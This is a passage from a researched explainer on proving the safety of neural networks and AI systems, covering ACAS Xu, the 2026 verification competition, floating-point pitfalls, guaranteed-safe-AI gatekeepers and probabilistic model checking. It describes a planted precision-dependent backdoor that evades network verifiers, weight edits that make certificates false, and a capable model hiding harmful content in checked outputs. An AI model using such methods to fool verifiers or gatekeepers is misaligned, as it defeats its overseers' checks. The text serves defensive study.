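The networks that Katz and colleagues checked came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first computed the advice as a lookup table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while 45 neural networks approximate it in about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has 300 hidden units, takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and advises the aircraft to fly on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly.

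These inputs, unlike camera pixels, can be used to write an exact specification. For example, "an intruder straight ahead and coming closer" is a set of ranges for five numbers. Researchers have settled on ten properties, including that the network outputs a turn command in that situation. They check four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 checks.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 checks, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The winning tool completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

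None of the 186 answers proves that the aircraft stay apart. The networks give new advice every second, so an aircraft that turns correctly now may turn back a moment later, and how far it has moved by then depends on its speed. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the *closed loop*, meaning the networks and the moving aircraft together. They defined a disaster as any position with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards from all such positions. For each group of positions, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads there. They repeated this step until no earlier position remained or they reached a starting position with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where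 the system is not yet active.

Bak and Tran rounded positions to a grid so that there would be finitely many. When the rounded system failed, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the aircraft also collided under the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. These assumptions favour the system, so the collisions are strong evidence against it. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speeds, but that result is weaker evidence for a real aircraft because it depends on the same assumptions. The networks were an early prototype, so neither result shows whether a system in service is safe.

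Closed-loop analysis can also prove a system safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did so for two simplified systems of the same kind after adding the aircraft's motion to the analysis. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) suggests using a network verifier to prove what the network does in certain regions of its input, and a model checker that uses those results as contracts when it analyses the rest of the system. The hospital robot's braking proof could use such a contract, but nobody can yet write one for its camera network. The grid method would not help either, because it works for networks of any size but only with a handful of inputs, and a camera supplies thousands.

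### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools took part that year. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 checks on 553 networks, run on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time scored zero. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

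The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no wrong answers. Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

The 94% is an average over very unequal tasks, and nearly a third of the checks concern tiny networks that filter sentences for chatbots. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show the spread:

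| Networks | Parameters in each | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

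Parameters are the numbers set during training, mostly weights. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, so size alone does not determine how hard a check is. The size of the set X and the way the network was built and trained also matter. Some of the VGG-16 checks let only a single pixel vary. No tool proved a single traffic-sign reader robust in any of its 45 checks. In another benchmark, the organisers picked 60 checks on image classifiers to cover a range of difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in a trial run with 1,000 seconds for each. The tool settled 38 of the 60.

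The sentence filters take as input a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence. To get a set X, the benchmark's designers reworded a sentence in many ways and drew a box around the resulting points. A counterexample is a point in that box, and it may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A proof covers the small filter but not the language model, so it doesn't apply to a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

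The vision transformers are the networks in the main competition most like current general-purpose models, which use the same basic architecture. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Even then, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled only 123 of 200 checks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. The judges also rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. ACT's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than α,β-CROWN's 123.

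Eight of the 13 tools lost points for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Most of these penalties went to one unfinished tool with a last-minute bug, but the winner was also penalised once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. As with seL4, the remedy is a written proof that a small independent program can check. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

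### The distance to current language models

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

Designers can close part of this gap by building networks that are easier to certify. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with more than a billion parameters whose structure limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a robustness certificate needs only a short calculation. This approach restricts which components designers can use. The method leaves out attention, the component a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other, because nobody has a straightforward way to limit its sensitivity. It therefore can't certify existing language models.

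*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on an existing model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It aimed to show that the model's next word, or piece of a word, stays the same when the numbers that encode the text change very slightly. The method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. A factor of 2 eliminated false certificates in all the cases tried, but reduced the share of text samples certified at the largest change from 54% to 40%. Because the factor is justified by experiment rather than proof, the result is good evidence about those samples but doesn't guarantee anything about others. Randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input, also works on large networks, but its guarantees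 hold only with a stated probability.

### A stable answer can be a wrong one

The competition's vision transformers take images made of 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The checks let every value move up or down by at most one, so a single robustness proof can cover as many as 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, different images, all of which look the same to a person. If the hospital proved its network robust around a photograph of a patient standing in the corridor, the proof would not cover the same patient one step to the left, because that step changes thousands of values by much more than one.

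The proof also starts from the network's own answer, so a network can be provably robust and wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a network that sorts records of particle-physics events into two classes. The network classified 71.9% of the 500,000 test cases correctly, yet a standard method certified 82.9% of them as robust. Only 62.7% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one case in five had a robustness certificate for a wrong answer.

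A better figure to ask a supplier for is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly after small changes. For the best of the image classifiers behind the competition's 60 hard checks, that share was 66% when each colour value could move by two steps out of 255. For the same type of network trained to withstand eight steps, it was 35%. Training for provable robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. Those two networks labelled about 84% and 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95%. Each of these shares describes a particular set of test pictures, and the proofs don't establish whether it carries over to new ones, which is a statistical question.

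Researchers have responded by choosing sets X that describe more than small changes to pixels. One competition benchmark covers every picture a camera could take while moving slightly in a room, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 checks. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which the hospital robot travels in about seven millionths of a second.

Another benchmark feeds the network under test with images from a second network, the *generator*. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. The property to be checked is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all distances and surroundings within given ranges. This property concerns recognising vehicles, not just keeping labels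 stable. α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A hospital could in principle use a generator that produces images of patients in corridors, on crutches or on the floor. The proof would then rely on the generator producing everything the real camera will see, and only a comparison with real pictures can support that assumption.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network as calculating with exact real numbers. The network in a robot uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. If the computer subtracts before it adds the 1, the answer is 1 in both formats. Graphics processors may change the order of operations from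 one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to build an attack. They added units to a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that the result of a sum like the one above switched the network between normal and sabotaged behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested verifiers in ten configurations on such networks, and all ten missed the sabotage that depended on precision and the hardest version of the sabotage that depended on the order of additions. The verifiers' proofs can be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but they do not hold for the program that runs.

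Someone has to plant the attack, so it matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier of the weights. For ordinary networks the danger looks much smaller. Murray searched three conventionally trained image classifiers for test pictures with false certificates and found none at the sizes of change for which people normally issue certificates. The search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights of the digit-reading network. The alterations cancel out in exact arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the original, but they magnify the rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false.

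Murray's remedy adds a term for rounding error to a simple check. The *margin* is the difference between the scores of the network's chosen label and the runner-up, and L is a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin is greater than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the label. With a margin of 3, an L of 8 and an ε of 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2.4, so the label is safe. The new check also computes the most that rounding could shift the scores anywhere within distance ε, and adds this to L × ε. If rounding added 0.7 in this example, the total would be 3.1, which exceeds the margin, and the label would not be certified.

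This check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. On the handwritten digits, the share of pictures with a correct and certified label fell from 95.4% to 95.2%. On a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 36% to 17%, but rose to 27.5% when the check used measurements of the network running at higher precision. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but not the program that carries out the calculations. The method covers fairly small networks of a simple type that follow the standard rounding rules. It could not certify any inputs with 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in large language models.

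VNN-COMP has faced the same problem. Before 2026, its judges allowed for rounding by loosening the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both counted as right. Counterexamples now have to stay within the original input limits, and the judges determine the network's output by running it in one fixed software version. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations. The supplier of a hospital robot could meet that condition by using one chip and one software version, but would have to repeat the proof whenever either changed.

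## Whether the safety of general-purpose AI could be proved

A language model with a trillion parameters is far too large for network verifiers, but some researchers think its safety could be proved without analysing or changing the network. They would let the model's outputs take effect only after a separate program has checked them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. The paper's 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

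Dalrymple and colleagues think that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants need a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that tests alone cannot supply one. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT in detail, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose a general-purpose model directs a robot that mixes chemicals in a hospital laboratory. The proposal needs three components:

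- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen after each action, such as how far the arm swings or how much a mixture heats up.
- The *safety specification* defines the acceptable outcomes, for example that a flask stays below 50°C.
- The *verifier* checks the proposed action against both, and produces a proof or a sound limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

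The guarantee may therefore be that the flask's probability of overheating is below one in a million. Martinez Suñe made this point to a critic who thought the approach depended on a failure rate of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and they think only the top three give strong guarantees. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest a world model that allows a set of human behaviours without assigning probabilities. Mitsch and colleagues modelled people this way, allowing everyone near their robot to walk in any direction at any speed up to V.

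### What the proof is about

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI mostly avoid proofs about the network itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of even a small language model are "completely intractable to reason about".

One option is to prove properties of individual outputs. The model proposes a program or a plan together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker accepts or rejects the proof. The model does not have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any faulty proof.

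Another option is to prove something once about a small *gatekeeper* between the model and the world. The hospital robot's braking rule is already one. If a language model chose the robot's route and speed, the rule would still make the robot brake whenever a person came too close. The proof covers any route, so it would remain valid under the same assumption about the camera network.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a more general design. A capable controller does the work, while a simple backup controller can bring the system to a safe state. Before each step, a gatekeeper checks whether the backup could still recover the system afterwards. If not, it switches to the backup immediately. Each check needs to cover only a few steps ahead, which answers the objection that proofs about the physical world will cover only short periods. However,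 the design works only where recovery is possible, such as when a robot can stop and put down a flask. A backup controller cannot retract medical advice after a patient has acted on it.

A clever model might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. Ammann proposes proving that only one answer is acceptable. The model can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information of its own choosing. Some engineering problems have only one acceptable answer, but a request for medical advice rarely does.

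### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Drones and DNA synthesisers would likewise not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

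Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how.

This is right in principle for an isolated computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It does not follow for a computer connected to a hospital, where a proof may be missing only because the axioms omit a relevant fact. For example, if they set no limit on how fast people move, nobody can prove that the delivery robot will stop in time, even though no patient runs at 100 kilometres per hour.

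Tegmark and Omohundro also expect verified code to replace neural networks in powerful systems. They think networks are special because they learn so easily, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, other AI tools could extract it as ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest testing extraction on a network trained to sort lists, a task for which programmers already have good algorithms. Success there would be weak evidence that extraction would work for recognising patients or diagnosing disease.

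Whichever version one prefers, the argument needs four premises:

1. People can specify harm precisely.
2. They can build a sufficiently accurate model of the world.
3. People or machines can find proofs at the necessary scale.
4. What holds in the model also holds for the physical system.

### Specifying harm

A file compressor is an easy case. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its main requirement, that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, fits in one line, and the project has proved it. But a program that left every file at its full size would also meet this requirement, so a buyer would need another one about size.

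Medical advice is much harder, because the same recommendation to take penicillin can cure one patient and kill another who is allergic. The specification therefore has to cover what happens to the patient as well as the words. Dalrymple and colleagues give a diagnostic system as one example, but they specify it with an English description of precise diagnosis and effective treatment, not a formula. They also consider requiring that a system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs. A simpler substitute for harm may fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a model required to recommend a doctor whenever there was any doubt could comply by recommending one every time.

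Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It is therefore unlikely to work for medical advice given in conversation. The laboratory robot's owners can specify some of its safety requirements, such as temperatures, volumes and areas the arm must not enter, but they would struggle to define "makes nothing harmful".

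Much of the dispute over DNA synthesis comes from confusing a narrow specification with a broad one. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes the idea of proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. A commenter on the essay replied that the proposal was only to prove that a machine cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both. A list of forbidden pathogens is easy to specify but would not include new ones.

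### Modelling the world

For the compressor, the world model is little more than the rules of the programming language and the assumption that the input is a string of bytes. Dickson argues that modeling serious threats from AI requires far more. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of their starting state.

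Ammann replies that the model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, which includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. A model that puts the flask's temperature below 50°C is correct if the flask is at 31°C. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider screening system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

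This answers the demand for a complete simulation well, but it leaves a difficult trade-off. A model in which anything can happen is sound but useless, because the verifier will reject every action. The model has to include every real danger while excluding enough impossible events that the verifier still permits the robot to act. One commenter on Ammann's essay called the idea that this is feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The protein test also covers only one route to harm, since DNA can code for a toxin without producing a virus.

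Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit. Formal diagrams brought the same advantage to the A320's braking logic, but a trial in a real laboratory can also reveal a reaction that nobody thought to list.

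Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore recommend a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model and switches control to a backup when the two disagree. Because the guarantee depends on the model, it makes sense to check the model during use, although the commenter who found the overapproximations laughable thought monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement before harm occurs.

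### Proofs written by AI

The labor required for proof used to be a strong objection to it. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, and the kernel is tiny compared with most software. AI has since weakened this objection.

In *DafnyBench*, a standard test, a model has to restore the hints that a prover needs to verify a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% when researchers repeated the test with newer models. Most attempts at harder tasks still failed in September 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a best score of 38% on 4,006 programming problems in Lean.

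A year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how its model Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), and a billion lines long according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Length is a poor measure of difficulty, but no team of people could have written either amount.

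Other projects have reduced what a proof must assume. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the security company Zellic used AI models, guided by experts, to prove how a whole Linux program behaves. The proof covers the machine instructions, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, helped by the existing proof.

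As with seL4, people have to trust the proof checker and the specification, but not whoever wrote the proof. The checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for general mathematics that takes 300 lines of Python. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrite a program to run faster and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. They don't need a new specification because the old program serves as one, but this means the new version will keep any mistake in the old program that the definition of equivalence covers.

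*AxDafny* (2026) shows how much a specification can omit. Its AI system wrote programs with proofs for 75 of 100 easy programming tasks, but only 32 of those programs passed the original tests. Of the rest, 39 ran out of time and four ran out of memory. On medium tasks, the system verified 52 programs, of which six passed. The tests found no wrong answers, so the failures didn't contradict the proofs. The specifications hadn't required the programs to finish within the time and memory limits.

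Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the results from *AxDafny* support it. Dickson had already expected AI to help more with proofs than with the modelling that comes before them. None of the new proofs about libraries and compilers covers the behaviour of the AI that wrote them.

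### From the model to the machine

A proof about software can carry over to a real machine quite well. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, a manned helicopter was among the systems built with seL4 and other verified components that withstood sustained attacks by security testers.

The guarantee covers less when the goal is a physical outcome. Dickson gives the example of the *Perseverance* rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

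Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one the proof covers, with no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that resists tampering. A hospital could use these to confirm that its laboratory robot runs the verified program, but it would still need inspections to find a worn gripper or a mislabelled bottle. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant, though a mislabelled bottle is a more urgent concern for a laboratory robot.

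### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme set up under David Dalrymple by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Nine teams were working on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

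The programme has since dropped its plan to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training into open-source tools for modelling and proof.

In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out the new plan in the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall handles data in defined formats, so it is much more like the file compressor than the medical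 adviser.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and according to its thesis, convincing demonstrations have yet to be produced. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical research at the University of Kent on analysing programs that involve probability. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples, so they can find mistakes in a specification before anyone relies on a proof based on it.

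## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A verifier might let a laboratory robot act because the stated risk of overheating is below one in a million. The robot's owner needs the supplier to explain what that probability measures. It may be the share of runs that go wrong, how often a sampling procedure would give a false bound, or how often random noise would change a label.

### A Markov model of a delivery

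The simplest model for *probabilistic model checking* is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

Suppose the hospital robot passes 20 people on each trip. In one encounter in 10,000, the camera network never reports the person, and nine times out of ten the person then steps aside. Each encounter therefore ends in contact with probability 0.00001. Let pₙ be the probability of contact when the robot still has n people to pass. Then p₀ = 0, and

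pₙ = 0.00001 + 0.99999 × pₙ₋₁

Applying this 20 times gives about 0.0002, or one trip in 5,000. If the hospital asks whether the probability of eventually touching someone is below 0.001, the answer for this model is yes. If nobody stepped aside, the probability would be about 0.002 and the answer would be no. A model checker solves equations like these for every state. The probability it returns is the share of trips with contact, and the result is a proof as long as the rates in the model are right.

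Some events, such as which way a visitor turns, can't sensibly be given a probability. A *Markov decision process* leaves these choices open, and the checker computes the worst-case probability over all possible choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes 25 years of such work, including an analysis of Bluetooth with models of more than 10 billion states. In one project, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran these checks repeatedly in their control software while their maps of the building changed.

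The value of such a proof also depends on the probability limit it checks. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for a simulated ship that updates its Markov models during the voyage and avoids the most dangerous situations. It met its requirements in 14 of 20 variants outside the approved conditions, while a fixed controller failed in all 20. However, one requirement was only that the probability of a near collision within the next 50 situations stay below 0.95, so a ship with a 90% chance of a near collision in that period would meet it.

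For a robot with a camera, the neural network's error rates are the hardest to find. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and network with a table. For each true situation, the table gives the probability of each answer the network might return, estimated from test images. The method does not analyse the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size, but it assumes that the mix of images in deployment is the same as in testing.

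That assumption can fail badly. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A single table of the network's accuracy, built from equal numbers of both, would show about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build one table for each kind of lighting, and derive an upper limit on the probability of error that holds whatever order the conditions come in. The limit doesn't cover a condition such as fog unless images of it were supplied.

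### Ten misses in a row

Testers usually measure how often a network misses a person in a single frame, but a robot hits someone only after many misses in a row. Suppose the hospital robot has ten frames to detect a person before it is too late to brake, and the network misses people in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With a billion encounters a day, this would happen about once in 270 million years.

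Now suppose that the network misses the patient in every frame of one encounter in 1,000, perhaps because the patient is lying on the floor. The probability of ten misses is then about 10⁻³, 10¹⁷ times higher than if the misses were independent. The network can still miss 1% of frames on average if it misses about 0.9% in all other encounters. A tester who records only the share of frames missed can't tell the two networks apart. In the Markov model of a delivery, missing one person in 1,000 raises the probability of contact to about 0.002 per trip, twice the hospital's limit.

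A Markov chain built from a table of error rates can easily miss errors that persist throughout an encounter, because it draws the network's answer afresh at every step. Engineers can fix this by adding a state variable, set once at the start of each encounter, that records whether the network can detect the person at all. But they have to recognize that the model needs this variable, and then measure how often people the network can't detect appear.

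Research on driverless cars has produced similar findings. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its software stops tracking the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) argues that a safety case needs an explicit formula connecting errors in single frames to sequences of errors, and that the formula may have to change with the conditions.

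Developers who add a second sensor can also go wrong by assuming that its errors are independent of the first's. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes three sensing systems that decide by majority vote, to avoid more than a billion hours of test driving. The vote is wrong only if at least two systems are wrong. If each errs with probability at most p, and any two err together with probability at most cp², then the vote errs with probability at most 3cp², because there are three pairs. If the errors are independent, c is 1, and with p at one in 10,000 the limit is three in 100 million. But if a tenth of each system's errors coincide with those of another, c is 1,000 and the limit rises to three in 100,000. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly combines two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours to reach a target of one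 failure in 10 million hours.

Experiments give little reason to assume independence. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers worked from the same requirements and each program ran on a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that for this problem the assumption "does not hold".

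Neural networks do no better. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found a correlation close to 0.60 even between the most diverse networks it tested, on simple classification tasks. If the failures of two detectors that each miss 1% of people had that correlation, both would miss the same person about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. The failures of a camera and a radar may well be less correlated than those of two networks, but this is hard to show because joint failures of very reliable systems are too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli made this point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

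### Sampling runs instead of solving equations

When a model is too large for a checker to solve, *statistical model checking* can run it many times with random choices and count how often the property fails. The runs are independent because the computer draws new random numbers for each one.

The number of runs needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the true probability of contact, and let X be 1 if a run ends in contact and 0 if it doesn't. After k runs, the estimate is the observed share of contacts. A non-negative quantity reaches a times its average with probability at most 1/a. Applying this to e raised to t times the total error gives, for any positive t,

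P(estimate − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tkε) × (average of e^(t(X − p)))^k

The average in brackets is at most e^(t²/8) for any X between 0 and 1. Choosing t = 4ε turns the right-hand side into e^(−2kε²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). For this to be no more than δ, we need

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. To estimate p to within 0.01, the hospital needs 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

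*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of the count and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. The paper also reports that many tools use formulas that give wrong intervals more often than they should. Of ten tools that let users choose the precision in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default. A common mistake is to keep sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, which makes a false result more likely than the stated confidence allows.

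Averages that depend on rare events with large consequences are especially risky to estimate. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 determines the whole average. A textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because 500 runs have about a 61% chance of missing the rare outcome. A sample without that outcome gives no sign that anything is missing.

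An error of 0.01 is also far too large for the hospital robot, whose probability of contact was about 0.0002. The number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with 1/ε², so estimating that probability to within 0.0001 takes 184 million runs. A fast simulator might manage that. But the 95% confidence level applies to repeated samples from the simulator. If the real corridor is darker than the simulated one, more runs will make the estimate for the simulated corridor more precise without correcting for the difference in lighting.

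### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* uses sampling to certify a network's answer for a single picture. The network labels thousands of copies of the picture, each with different random noise in every pixel, and the system returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so a label that leads by a wide margin will remain the most common.

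Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far this reaches. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability at least q, with q above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

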